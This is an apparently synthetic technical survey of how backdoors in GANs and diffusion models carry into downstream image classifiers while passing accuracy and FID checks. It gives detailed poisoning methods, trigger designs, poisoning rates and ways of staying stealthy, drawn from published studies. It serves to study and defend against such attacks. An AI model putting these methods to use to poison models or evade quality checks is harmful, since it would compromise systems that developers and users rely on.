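# Why backdoors in generative-model pipelines pass accuracy and image-quality checks

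## Backdoors, synthetic training data and the three usual measurements

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called a trigger. The trigger may be a small square in the corner of a picture, a faint texture across the whole picture or, in text, a single word. An image classifier with a backdoor labels ordinary pictures about as well as any other classifier, but gives pictures that contain the trigger the label the attacker chose. Attackers usually plant backdoors by data poisoning, which means altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as they want.

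In early work on backdoors, the poisoned data were mostly tampered photographs. Many developers now train classifiers partly or wholly on images from a generative model, and an attacker who controls that model can plant a backdoor in the classifier without touching the developer's own photographs or code. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, backdoors planted this way worked while two routine checks stayed close to their normal values. These were the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images and Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a score of how closely generated images resemble real ones.

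How common synthetic training images are depends on what one counts. Dimensional Research surveyed 709 professionals online for Voxel51's *2026 State of Visual and Physical AI Survey* and found that 40% use synthetic data today and 63% expect it to become their main source of training data. Voxel51 sells tools for managing such data. Its definition of "synthetic" includes simulated video and sensor readings, so the share who train on image-generator output is probably smaller. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026) reviews 160 studies that trained diagnostic models on generated medical images. About three quarters of them used generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older design in which one network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Adding generated images to real ones raised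 classification accuracy by a median of 4.3%. Training on generated images alone generally did worse than training on real ones.

### From a downloaded generator to a deployed classifier

For example, a developer may have too few photographs to train a traffic-sign classifier. The developer downloads an image generator from a public hosting site and generates pictures one class at a time, either by choosing a class label or by typing a prompt such as "stop sign". Each picture goes into the training set under the class requested, so nobody has to label it by hand. The developer may discard the worst pictures and add any available photographs. The developer then trains the classifier as usual, tests it on images held back from training, and deploys it.

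Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, ran this pipeline with thirteen public text-to-image models and no attacker. They used 200 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and trained classifiers only on generated pictures. They validated each classifier on further generated pictures during training, kept the version with the lowest validation loss, and then tested it on real photographs, 50 per class. When the prompts contained just the class name, accuracy on the real photographs fell as the generators got newer, although the newer generators matched their prompts better and made more attractive images. They found that the newer models produce a narrower range of pictures. So even without an attacker, the look of the images is a poor guide to what a classifier will learn from them.

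An attacker can poison this pipeline at several points. The oldest route is through the real photographs, or through a contractor who trains the classifier for the developer. Further upstream, an attacker can mark some of the images used to train the generator. An attacker who trains the generator can also change the training procedure, as Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) did in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* Without the trigger, their altered model behaved like an untampered one. The attacker can then upload the finished generator to a hosting site. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker publishes a generator for a specialised and sensitive task, and that a user downloads it to enlarge a dataset.

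A poisoned generator is one that puts triggers, or other content chosen by the attacker, into some of its outputs. Its trigger rate is the share of its images that contain the trigger. A downstream classifier is one trained partly or wholly on the poisoned generator's output. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) stress in *Data-Chain Backdoor* that the user does nothing unusual from the download onwards. The user samples images and trains the classifier by the standard method, and the backdoor comes from the generated images.

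### A stop sign with a yellow square

The standard example of a backdoor comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, and it involves no generator. They worked with 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To the training data they added copies of stop signs with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and gave those copies the label "speed limit". Speed-limit signs were thus the target class, the one to which the attacker wants triggered inputs assigned, and stop signs were the victim class, whose images the classifier is to get wrong. The three stickers they tried gave these results:

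| Sticker | Average accuracy, unmarked signs | Accuracy, unmarked speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

With the flower, average accuracy on unmarked signs was slightly higher than after honest training. With the bomb sticker, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs (third column) was twelve percentage points lower, and most of that loss doesn't show in the average. A user who checked each class separately could have seen this figure, but would have needed an honestly trained network for comparison to know it was low. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

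Groups of neurons in the network's last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was in view. The backdoor can be pictured as a small second network that detects the sticker and overrides the main one, although both share the weights of a single network of ordinary design. Images without the sticker don't activate these neurons, so a test on clean images does not reveal the backdoor.

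The backdoor also partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues took a poisoned network trained on American signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The resulting network scored 74.9% on unmarked Swedish signs, against 72.7% for one retrained from a clean network. When the trigger was present, its score fell to 61.6%, while the clean network's successor scored 70.2%. Reusing other people's models is routine, and 72% of the teams in the Voxel51 survey fine-tune public models, which means they continue training them. The Swedish network, however, inherited the poisoned weights directly. A downstream classifier receives only images from its generator, so the generator has to reproduce the trigger in those images for the backdoor to carry over.

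### Wrong labels and right labels

The marked stop signs in *BadNets* carried a false label, so the attack is an example of dirty-label poisoning. Someone looking through the training set may notice a stop sign among the speed-limit signs, and according to the 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, manual inspection would probably expose such samples.

Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, asked whether a backdoor could work without false labels. In clean-label poisoning, every altered image keeps its correct label. The attacker marks only pictures of the target class, so the training set might contain birds with a small mark on them, all labelled "bird". If the attack works, the classifier learns to associate the mark with birds and later classifies a marked aeroplane as a bird. However, the classifier can also recognise the birds by their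 ordinary features, so it can fit the training data without using the mark. Turner and colleagues therefore altered the birds slightly to make them harder to recognise, so that the classifier would rely more on the mark. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks still generally need a larger share of poisoned images than dirty-label attacks and succeed less often.

When a generator produces the training images, the label is the class that the user requested, which changes how dirty-label and clean-label poison compare. With dirty-label poison, the user asks for a yield sign and gets a stop sign with a coloured square on it. Lu and colleagues consider such attacks ineffective in this kind of pipeline because the mismatch is obvious. That assumes someone looks at the images, and in the medical review only 50 of the 160 studies included any evidence from human readers.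 With clean-label poison, the user asks for a stop sign and gets a stop sign with a mark on it, so a reader has no error to find. Clean-label poison requires more poisoned images, but this is less of an obstacle with a generator because whoever poisons it can influence how often the mark appears.

### How a diffusion model draws a chosen class

Most of the generators in the recent experiments are diffusion models. To train one, a developer takes an image x_0 and mixes it with random Gaussian noise ε, in a proportion that depends on a step number t:

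x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The quantity a_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so x_t goes from the original picture to almost pure noise. A neural network takes the noisy image, the step number and a code c for the class, and estimates the noise as ε̂(x_t, t, c). Training adjusts the network to minimize the squared error ||ε − ε̂(x_t, t, c)||², averaged over all images, steps and draws of noise. This objective has no term that separates the object in a picture from everything else in it. If the stop signs in the training data usually carry a yellow square, a network that accounts for the square has a lower error than one that leaves it out.

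To make a new picture, the sampling program starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise for the requested class, removes part of it, and repeats until an image remains. The original procedure, DDPM, goes back through every step used in training, often a thousand, and adds a little fresh noise along the way. A later procedure, DDIM, is much faster because it skips most of the steps. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used 50 steps for most of their generators and four for versions built for speed. Text-to-image models replace the class code with an encoding of the prompt. Stable Diffusion, the best-known family of these models, works on a compressed form of the image that a separate network expands at the end. The user supplies only the class or the prompt. In the attack Lu and colleagues describe, an ordinary class name is enough to make the trigger appear.

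### Clean accuracy, attack success rate and FID

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that a classifier labels correctly. For a classifier f and n test images x_i with labels y_i,

clean accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[f(x_i) = y_i]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The images can come from two places. A real test set consists of held-out images from the world. A synthetic test set consists of held-out images from the generator under test, with the requested classes as their labels. A developer who turned to generated data for want of photographs may have little besides the synthetic set. If the generator is poisoned, some of those test images may contain the trigger as well, and the accuracy measured on them is then not strictly clean.

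Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the classifier assigns to the target class. Write τ(x) for the image x with the trigger added and k for the target class. Over m test images,

ASR = (1/m) Σ 1[f(τ(x_i)) = k]

An ASR means little without the ASR of a classifier trained on clean data for comparison. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten equally common classes, Aiken and colleagues measured an ASR of 11.6% for such a classifier. A classifier unaffected by the trigger would score roughly that if the triggered test images came from all ten classes, since a tenth of them would already belong to the target class. Papers differ on whether they exclude images from the target class, so small differences in ASR between papers deserve little weight.

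FID concerns the images and involves no downstream classifier. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it to judge generators. The computation begins with Inception-v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Each image passes through it as far as the last pooling layer, just before the network would choose a class, and the 2,048 numbers at that layer serve as the image's features. One then takes the mean and covariance of these features over a set of real images, and again over a set of generated ones, for which Heusel and colleagues used 50,000 images. FID is the distance between the two results:

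FID = ||μ_r − μ_g||² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

Here μ_r and μ_g are the mean feature vectors of the real and generated images. Σ_r and Σ_g are their covariance matrices, which measure how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power 1/2 denotes a matrix square root. The first term measures how far apart the means are, and the second measures how much the spreads differ. For a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the means of two sets differ by 0.1 and their standard deviations are 1 and 1.2, the distance is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

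A lower FID means the two sets are more similar. Heusel and colleagues lowered one generator's FID on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, from 21.4 to 12.5 by improving its training. The formula gives the exact squared Fréchet distance between two Gaussian distributions, and they assumed that the features follow a Gaussian distribution. Real features may not, and two sets whose features have equal means and covariances have an FID of zero even if they differ in other ways.

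To test whether FID responds to damage, they blurred the faces, added noise, covered parts with black rectangles, twisted them into swirls, and replaced some with unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the amount of each kind of damage. But these changes were large. The mildest replacement affected a quarter of the images, whereas a trigger may occupy a few pixels in some images of one class. Statistics computed over a whole set dilute such a small change. The Inception Score, an older measure from *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans et al., 2016), is higher when Inception classifies the generated images confidently and the images together cover many classes, but it does not compare them with real images.

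Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves can report all three numbers, as Aiken and colleagues do. The developer who downloaded the generator has, in practice, only clean accuracy and FID. Clean accuracy requires labelled test images, and FID requires sets of real and generated images. ASR requires τ, and therefore the trigger, which the attacker has no reason to disclose. Defenders can try to reconstruct a trigger from a suspect model, but that is a separate and laborious investigation. Published practice is similar. All 160 studies in the medical review measured the performance of the downstream model, which was a condition for inclusion, and 101 reported an automated measure of image quality.

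Attackers design backdoors to pass both accuracy and image-quality checks. Gu and colleagues assumed that the user would reject any network whose accuracy on held-out images fell below a set threshold, and they required the poisoned network to meet it. Aiken and colleagues required that the poisoned generator's FID barely change. The goals of Lu and colleagues' attack included image quality comparable to a clean generator's and high downstream accuracy on clean inputs.

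## Generators that misbehave only when given a trigger

In the earliest backdoored generators, the attacker put the trigger in the generator's input, which is a list of random numbers for a GAN and the starting noise for a diffusion model. Some models also take a prompt or a guiding picture. The attacker trains the generator to make ordinary images from ordinary inputs, and something else, such as one particular picture, from inputs that contain the trigger. Researchers developed the main versions of this attack between 2020 and 2023 and usually cited FID as evidence that the backdoor was well hidden. None of the experiments in this section trained a downstream classifier.

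### GANs with a marked noise vector

*BAAAN* (Salem, Sautter and colleagues, 2020) presented the first published backdoor attack on GANs. The numbers in a GAN's input vector normally come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Setting the last number to −100 triggered the backdoor. During training, one discriminator compared the images from ordinary vectors with the original dataset, and a second compared the images from vectors containing the trigger with whatever the attacker wanted. Training therefore directly rewarded the generator for producing good images from ordinary vectors, which are also the images FID measures.

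They trained such generators on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CelebA. At first the attacker's target was part of the same dataset, such as only the cars, birds and planes in CIFAR-10. Given ordinary noise, the generators had FIDs of 4.4 on MNIST, 8.7 on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 on CelebA. The MNIST score was 0.8% worse than a clean GAN's, and the other two were 1 to 2% better.

A harder test used a CIFAR-10 generator that produced handwritten digits when it received marked noise. Its FID on ordinary noise was again 8.7, which was 1.6% worse than the clean GAN's. The digits had an FID of 4.6, about 3.4% worse than a clean GAN's. The percentages for the earlier CIFAR-10 test and this one imply clean scores of about 8.8 and 8.6, so differences this small are probably within the variation between clean measurements.

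### Target fidelity and attack stealth

*The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) describes two objectives for the attacker. Target fidelity means that triggered inputs produce the output the attacker chose. Attack stealth means that ordinary inputs still produce the normal range of images.

Rawat and colleagues first tried plain data poisoning, in which the attacker only adds target images to the generator's training set. If p of the p + n training images are targets, the generator should in theory produce targets at a rate of p/(p + n) from ordinary noise, because nothing in the data ties them to a particular input. They needed a share of at least 10% for the generator to reproduce the targets reasonably well, but by then the attack was poorly hidden and training had become unstable. At a rate of 10%, someone who looked at 50 generated images would expect to see five targets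 and would have a 0.5% chance of seeing none.

Rawat and colleagues therefore changed the training objective as well, so that it penalized the generator for missing the target on the trigger input and for departing from normal images on all other inputs. An attacker can apply this method to a generator that has already been trained, which is much faster than training one from scratch. StyleGAN, which generates high-resolution faces, takes more than 41 days to train on a single graphics processor. Rawat and colleagues needed less than a day on the same kind of processor to add a backdoor that made it produce a stop sign when given the trigger. Pixel values in its ordinary faces changed by just over 2% on average.

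For smaller generators, the target was a cartoon devil's face. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. Its last two columns show the squared distance between the generator's images and the devil's face, where zero would be an exact copy.

| CIFAR-10 generator | FID | Closest of one million ordinary samples | Closest image found by a targeted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 51.4 | 1,078 | 263 |
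| Backdoored with the method of Salem and colleagues | 54.3 | 337 | 0.2 |
| New objective, trained from scratch | 53.6 | 857 | 0.5 |
| New objective, retrained | 51.5 | 1,069 | 0.002 |
| New objective, retrained with extra units | 51.6 | 1,078 | 363 |

The honest generator's FID is far higher here than in *BAAAN* because the two teams used different GAN designs, so scores are comparable only within the table. Both retrained generators scored almost the same as the honest one. The older method raised FID by about 6% on CIFAR-10 and by about a quarter on MNIST, from 7.7 to 9.7. Rawat and colleagues describe this as only marginally poorer. A user might have noticed the difference on MNIST, but only if they also had the honest generator.

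Inspecting outputs did little to reveal the backdoors. Rawat and colleagues drew a million images from each of eleven backdoored generators and found none that resembled the devil's face. For eight of the generators, the closest image was about as far from the face as the closest image from a generator without a backdoor. For the other three, it was clearly closer, so some of the target had probably leaked into ordinary output, but only someone who already had the devil's face could have measured the distance.

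A targeted search did better. It adjusts an input step by step to bring the output as close as possible to a given picture. It recovered the face from nine of the eleven generators, but it also requires the defender to have the face, or at least a good guess at it. The two generators on which it failed had extra units, and the attack had left blocks of zeros in their weight matrices, which a defender could find by examining the weights. The backdoored StyleGAN had no such pattern.

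### The same idea in diffusion models

Chou, Chen and Ho extended the attack to diffusion models in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, calling their version BadDiffusion. The attacker adds a faint picture to the noise from which sampling starts. In one demonstration, adding a picture of eyeglasses made a model trained on celebrity faces generate a particular image of a cat. Chou and colleagues assumed that users would compute FID before accepting a downloaded model and reject it if the score was worse than advertised.

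The researchers started from a public CIFAR-10 model released by Google and continued its training with different shares of poisoned data. They measured success by comparing the output from triggered noise with the target picture, so their figures are not attack success rates in the sense used for classifiers. The table shows results for two triggers and one target, a picture of a hat. Structural similarity is 1 when two images are identical.

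| Share of poisoned data | FID, grey square | Similarity to hat, grey square | FID, stop sign | Similarity to hat, stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (Google's model) | 14.83 | 0.00 | 14.83 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 8.53 | 0.31 | 8.32 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 8.81 | 0.97 | 7.57 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 10.25 | 1.00 | 7.77 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 19.09 | 1.00 | 7.77 | 1.00 |

Chou, Chen and Ho conclude that 5% is enough in most settings, but judging by their similarity scores, the backdoor seems to have become reliable only at about 10%. At that share, FID was much better than for Google's original model, perhaps because the backdoored model had extra training. The right comparison would be with a model given the same extra training on clean data. They report an FID of 28.59 for such a model and call it better than the original's 14.83, which cannot be right because lower is better. How much the poison itself worsened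 FID at low shares is therefore unknown.

FID rose under some of the heavier poisoning. With the grey square as the trigger and another target picture, it went from 9.92 at 5% poison to 55.42 at 90%. With the stop sign as the trigger, it stayed between 7 and 9 at every share from 5% upwards, for all five targets. An attacker who can choose the trigger and needs only 10% poison can therefore avoid the higher scores.

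The backdoor was fairly fragile. Chou, Chen and Ho found by accident that they could disable it by clipping pixel values to the normal range at every sampling step. With the grey square as the trigger, the hat as the target and 20% of the training data poisoned, clipping raised the mean squared error between output and target from 0.00001 to 0.11. FID for images generated from ordinary noise was 8.89 without clipping and 8.90 with it, so it did not distinguish a working backdoor from a disabled one. Faster samplers also weakened the attack. With the stop sign as the trigger and 10% of the data poisoned, the error was 0.009 under the original DDPM procedure and 0.128 under DDIM, close to the 0.148 of an untampered model.

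Later tests found worse image quality. In *BackdoorDM*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) repeated four attacks of this type on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison and measured FIDs from 13.50 to 58.19, with BadDiffusion at 18.21. The attack with the highest FID was designed to make the trigger invisible in the noise. They included no clean model for comparison, so we can't tell how much of each score the backdoor caused, but 58 is so far above the others that a user would probably have noticed the lower quality. On celebrity faces, with the eyeglasses as trigger, the cat as target and 50% poison, BadDiffusion had an FID of 57.43 and mostly failed to produce the cat. Chou, Chen and Ho had reported an FID of 7.51 and near-perfect copies of the cat. Lin and colleagues trained for half as long, and they suggest that high-resolution images may need more training.

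### A trigger in the guiding picture

ControlNet is an add-on for Stable Diffusion that lets a user steer the composition of an image with a second picture, such as a map of edges. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) planted a backdoor in this add-on. Their trigger was their company's logo, placed in the bottom right corner and filling a tenth of the picture. They added it to the photograph before computing the edge map, and its outline appeared in the map. When the logo was present, the model was supposed to ignore the prompt and produce an explicit image chosen by the attacker.

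The attack needed only poisoned data, with no change to the training procedure. Such poisoning failed for Rawat and colleagues, but it works here because each training example pairs an image with a guiding picture, so the poisoned examples can tie the target to the logo.

Lapid and Dubin trained on 1,000 images from each of two datasets and tested on 100. They counted an attack as successful if a separate classifier labeled the output explicit and the output resembled the chosen image closely enough. When 50 of the training images (5%) were poisoned, the attack on ImageNet succeeded 100% of the time for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 98% for version 2. On celebrity faces, the rates were 96% and 74%.

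More poisoned data did not always raise the rate. On faces with version 2, it was 98% with 1% of the data poisoned, 74% with 5% and 92% with 10%. With 100 test images, the choice of images could shift the rate by a few percentage points but could hardly explain the 24-point drop between 1% and 5%, so results probably vary a lot between training runs.

Lapid and Dubin tested clean quality by generating images without the logo and comparing them with reference images on two measures of pixel error, one of structural similarity and two that use neural networks. They did not compute FID. They conclude that the images were indistinguishable from those of an unpoisoned ControlNet, but they published scores only for poisoned ones. Most scores changed little between 1% and 10% poison. The clearest decline was on faces with version 2, where similarity measured by CLIP, a network that compares the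 content of images, fell from 0.69 to 0.61. The evidence that this backdoor is invisible in normal use is therefore weaker than for the GANs, where the researchers also measured generators without a backdoor.

### Why ordinary samples look normal

A user computes FID on images that the generator makes from ordinary inputs. If an ordinary input activates the backdoor with probability q, about qN of N generated images will show the attacker's target. In these attacks q is usually far smaller than 1 in 50,000, so the expected number of such images in a sample of 50,000 is usually far below one.

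In the GANs of Salem and colleagues, the trigger is an input value of −100 in place of a number that the user's program normally draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. The probability of drawing −100 or lower is about 10^−2174. The network might also react to less extreme values, but the probability of drawing even −10 or lower is only about 10^−23.

In a diffusion model, the trigger shifts many noise values slightly. A grey square of 14 by 14 pixels, the size used for BadDiffusion, covers 588 values in a colour image. Suppose it raises the mean of each by 0.5. In ordinary noise, the average of these 588 values has a standard deviation of 1/√588, or about 0.04. That average would have to exceed 0.25, six standard deviations above zero, for ordinary noise to look more like triggered noise than untriggered noise. This happens less than once in a billion draws.

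One defence, *TERD* (2024), depends on this gap. It estimates the trigger from the suspect model, then calculates how probable each noise image is with and without the trigger, and discards those that are more probable with it. In tests by Lin and colleagues, it separated triggered from ordinary noise without error for three attacks. But when a developer generates training images from the computer's own random noise, there is no triggered noise for this filter to remove.

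Rawat and colleagues proved two general results about the trade-off. First, if the target images lie outside the normal range, perfect stealth requires that the trigger inputs have probability zero under ordinary sampling. Second, if the trigger is a possible ordinary input, the target differs from all normal images by some minimum distance, and the generator is a continuous function, then some inputs near the trigger must produce abnormal images. The probability of drawing one is above zero but can be too small to matter. Rawat and colleagues give the example of a generator with 128 input numbers that misbehaves whenever all are positive. That region is large, but a random input falls in it with probability 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39.

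In the extreme case, a program contains a clean generator, a malicious one and a switch between them. On ordinary inputs, it produces exactly the same images as the clean generator, so FID and any other measurement of those images are also the same. A defender could still find the switch by reading the program.

A test set without the logo or the trigger word will not activate the backdoor either, even though guiding pictures and prompts are not random draws. Clean accuracy also does not reveal the backdoor, because a classifier trained on the generator's ordinary images does not acquire one.

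### Who controls the input

The main objection to these attacks is that they require access to the initial noise. Aiken and colleagues note that earlier studies reached success rates near 100% with the trigger in the noise, but argue that this has little practical value because an attacker cannot reach the initial noise on a victim's machine. In the traffic-sign example, the developer's computer draws the noise for every stop sign, so the attacker cannot add the trigger to it.

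Rawat and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. An insider might control the inputs, or an outsider might know the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random numbers. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so the attacker could publish the generator with sample code that sets a fixed seed, and choose as the trigger a noise vector that this code will draw. They add that a company might have to withdraw its generator, and everything built with it, if it learned that the generator could produce offensive images, even if none had ever appeared. These risks to the company are real, but the fixed seed guarantees only one target image, and one image among thousands would probably not plant a backdoor in a classifier.

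The objection has less force when the trigger is in a guiding picture or a prompt, because users often take these from other people. Much of the later work used such triggers. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) traces this work from poisoned captions with trigger words to an attack that edits a few of the model's parameters and needs no training data. In one attack that Lin and colleagues tested, a single non-Latin character in the prompt turned dogs into cats in 96.8% of images, though the images reflected hardly anything else in the prompt. However, a developer who builds a training set usually writes the prompts, which may be little more than class names. To poison a classifier trained on that set, the generator has to misbehave on ordinary noise and ordinary class names, as Aiken and colleagues' generator does.

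## A diffusion model trained on a crudely poisoned dataset

Poisoned training data alone can make a generator produce faulty images from ordinary noise and class names. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (2023), Pan, Yao and colleagues poisoned diffusion models much as Gu and colleagues had poisoned a traffic-sign classifier, by adding visible trigger marks and false labels to training images. They left the training procedure unchanged. The poisoned models' FID stayed close to normal, although most of the images they generated for one class contained the trigger. However, classifiers trained on the generated images often did not acquire the backdoor.

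### Marks and false captions

Pan and colleagues trained a diffusion model from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on two smaller collections of photographs, ImageNette and Caltech15. ImageNette has ten ImageNet classes, including churches, golf balls and garbage trucks, and Caltech15 has 15 classes with 200 pictures each.

The two triggers were a black-and-white square a tenth the size of the image and a Hello Kitty pattern laid faintly over the whole picture. To poison ImageNette, the researchers added a trigger to pictures from the nine classes other than garbage truck and changed their captions to "A photo of a garbage truck". The target class was deer in CIFAR-10 and binoculars in Caltech15. The researchers never put a trigger on a genuine picture of the target class.

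The poisoning rates considered range from 1% to 20% of the training set, and the main results cover 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. The share within the target class is much higher, because every false caption names that class. In Caltech15, 10% poisoning adds 300 marked pictures of other things to the 200 genuine pictures of binoculars, so 60% of the pictures captioned "binoculars" are marked. At the same rate, the share is 49.6% in ImageNette and 50.0% in CIFAR-10. Even 1% poisoning gives 9.0% in ImageNette and 13.0% in Caltech15.

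### An FID score for the other classes

With 10% poison, Pan and colleagues measured these FIDs:

| Dataset | Clean model | Poisoned, square | Poisoned, Hello Kitty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.868 | 5.460 | 6.005 |
| ImageNette | 22.912 | 22.879 | 22.939 |
| Caltech15 | 46.489 | 44.260 | 45.351 |

Four of the six poisoned models scored better than the clean model. On ImageNette, the poison changed the score by less than 0.2%. A user comparing these scores would have no reason to suspect any of the models.

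But Pan and colleagues present the scores as evidence about non-target prompts, which request any class except the target. They generated as many images as the training set contains, but they don't say how many came from each class or which real photographs they used as the reference. If they used only non-target prompts, as their text implies, the ImageNette score included no images generated for the target class, "garbage truck". The table would then show only that the poison did little harm to other classes, such as churches and golf balls, as one would expect.

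Scoring all ten classes would include the garbage trucks, but they would make up only a tenth of the images. FID also doesn't use captions, so a church generated in place of a truck would count as one more church.

A smaller experiment comes closer to testing this. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 500 captioned pictures of cats and dogs, then generated 1,000 pictures and measured their FID and the share that were marked. When they raised the poisoning rate from 10% to 50%, the marked share rose from 24.8% to 76.0%, but FID rose only from 14.9 to 15.2. They give no score for a clean model and again do not identify the reference images. If the reference images included the marked training pictures, FID would have stayed low.

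Lin and colleagues measured a far worse FID, 105.20, when they tested this attack in their benchmark with detailed descriptions as prompts instead of "A photo of a" and a class name. The other attacks on text-to-image models scored between 17.67 and 38.25. The researchers also used the language model GPT-4o to judge the images, and it found only 19.5% of the content described in the clean prompts, so users would have rejected this generator. As in their CIFAR-10 tests, however, they reported no clean model for comparison, so the fine-tuning itself may have caused the poor results.

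### Trigger amplification

Pan and colleagues used the target prompt to generate 1,000 images from each Stable Diffusion model. One classifier identified the object in each image, and another detected whether the trigger was present. The trigger classifier was 99.5% accurate on ImageNette and 98.2% on Caltech15. The table shows the results for 10% poisoning. The last three columns are shares of the generated images.

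| Dataset and trigger | Marked share of target class in training | Marked, wrong object | Marked, right object | All marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, square | 49.6% | 54.0% | 19.4% | 73.4% |
| ImageNette, Hello Kitty | 49.6% | 52.1% | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Caltech15, square | 60.0% | 69.6% | 24.4% | 94.0% |
| Caltech15, Hello Kitty | 60.0% | 52.8% | 20.6% | 73.4% |

In every row, the trigger is more common in the generated images than in the training images of the same class. Pan and colleagues call this trigger amplification. On ImageNette with the square, the share of images with the trigger rose from 49.6% to 73.4%, a considerable increase but much smaller than a comparison with the overall 10% would suggest. On CIFAR-10, the share rose from 50.0% to 88.4% with the DDPM sampler and to 63.5% with a sampler that adds more randomness.

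The model generates most of the wrong objects because half of the training pictures captioned "garbage truck" showed something else, and a diffusion model learns to reproduce the mixture it is trained on. When Pan and colleagues changed the captions without adding a trigger, 51.8% of the generated images showed the wrong object, close to the share in the training data. The marked garbage trucks are more surprising, because the training data contained none.

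Guidance seems to account for many of them. This is a standard technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the sampling program estimates the noise once with the prompt c and once without it (∅), then exaggerates the difference by a weight w:

ε̃ = ε̂(x_t, t, ∅) + w · [ε̂(x_t, t, c) − ε̂(x_t, t, ∅)]

With w = 1, the result is the estimate for the prompt. Larger weights strengthen whatever distinguishes images with that prompt from images in general. In the poisoned data, the square appears only with the caption "garbage truck", so guidance should strengthen it along with the features of real trucks.

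The measurements fit this account. For ImageNette with the square and 10% poison, Pan and colleagues found the following:

| Guidance weight | Marked, wrong object | Marked, right object | All marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 5.6% | 54.6% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 13.0% | 65.4% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 19.4% | 73.4% |
| 10 | 55.1% | 22.6% | 77.7% |

Amplification was slight at a weight of 1. As the weight increased from 1 to 10, the share of wrong objects rose by only six percentage points, while the share of marked trucks quadrupled. The user chooses this weight, usually to get better-looking pictures, and so affects the trigger rate without knowing it.

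Diffusion models also seem to pick up recurring patterns in their training images easily. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, 2025) inserted logos inconspicuously into training images, and the resulting models reproduced the logos without any trigger word in the prompt.

Of the garbage truck images generated by the poisoned ImageNette model, 73.4% contain the square, so the chance that four random ones are all free of it is about 0.5%. More than half of the images also show the wrong object. FID did not reveal these defects, but a user who opened the folder would have noticed them immediately.

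### From marked trucks to other marked objects

The amount of poison also affects which marked images the generator produces. Pan and colleagues found that at a 1% poisoning rate, most of the extra marked images showed the right object, while at 10%, most marked images showed the wrong one. They call this change a phase transition. Pan and Yao summarize it as "More Poison, More Mismatch" in their talk slides, *Data Poison Diffusion Models*.

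With the square as the trigger, the shares at 5% and 10% were:

| Dataset | Poison | Marked, wrong object | Marked, right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 5% | 33.8% | 16.4% |
| ImageNette | 10% | 54.0% | 19.4% |
| Caltech15 | 5% | 52.8% | 37.6% |
| Caltech15 | 10% | 69.6% | 24.4% |

"Phase transition" implies a sudden change, and measurements at four poisoning rates are too few to show one. On ImageNette, the number of marked trucks even rose slightly when the poisoning rate went from 5% to 10%, although they became a smaller share of all marked images.

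The shift itself is plausible. At a 1% poisoning rate, about nine in ten ImageNette pictures captioned "garbage truck" show a garbage truck, so the model mostly learns to draw trucks. The marked pictures show churches, golf balls and seven other kinds of object. They have little in common except the mark, so the model can learn the mark long before it learns to draw any of these objects for the truck prompt. At higher rates, it sees enough of the wrong objects to draw them too.

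### Classifiers that lost the backdoor

A developer would train a classifier on these images, and Pan and colleagues did the same. They trained one ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the poisoned photographs and another on an equal number of images from the poisoned generator. The final version of the study, from December 2024, gives averages over five runs:

| Dataset and trigger | Poison | ASR, photographs | ASR, generated images | Accuracy, photographs | Accuracy, generated images |
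|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, square | 1% | 87.7% | 0.9% | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| ImageNette, square | 5% | 99.7% | 52.5% | 99.5% | 94.9% |
| ImageNette, Hello Kitty | 1% | 67.5% | 0.9% | 99.4% | 97.1% |
| ImageNette, Hello Kitty | 5% | 97.2% | 10.8% | 99.4% | 95.0% |
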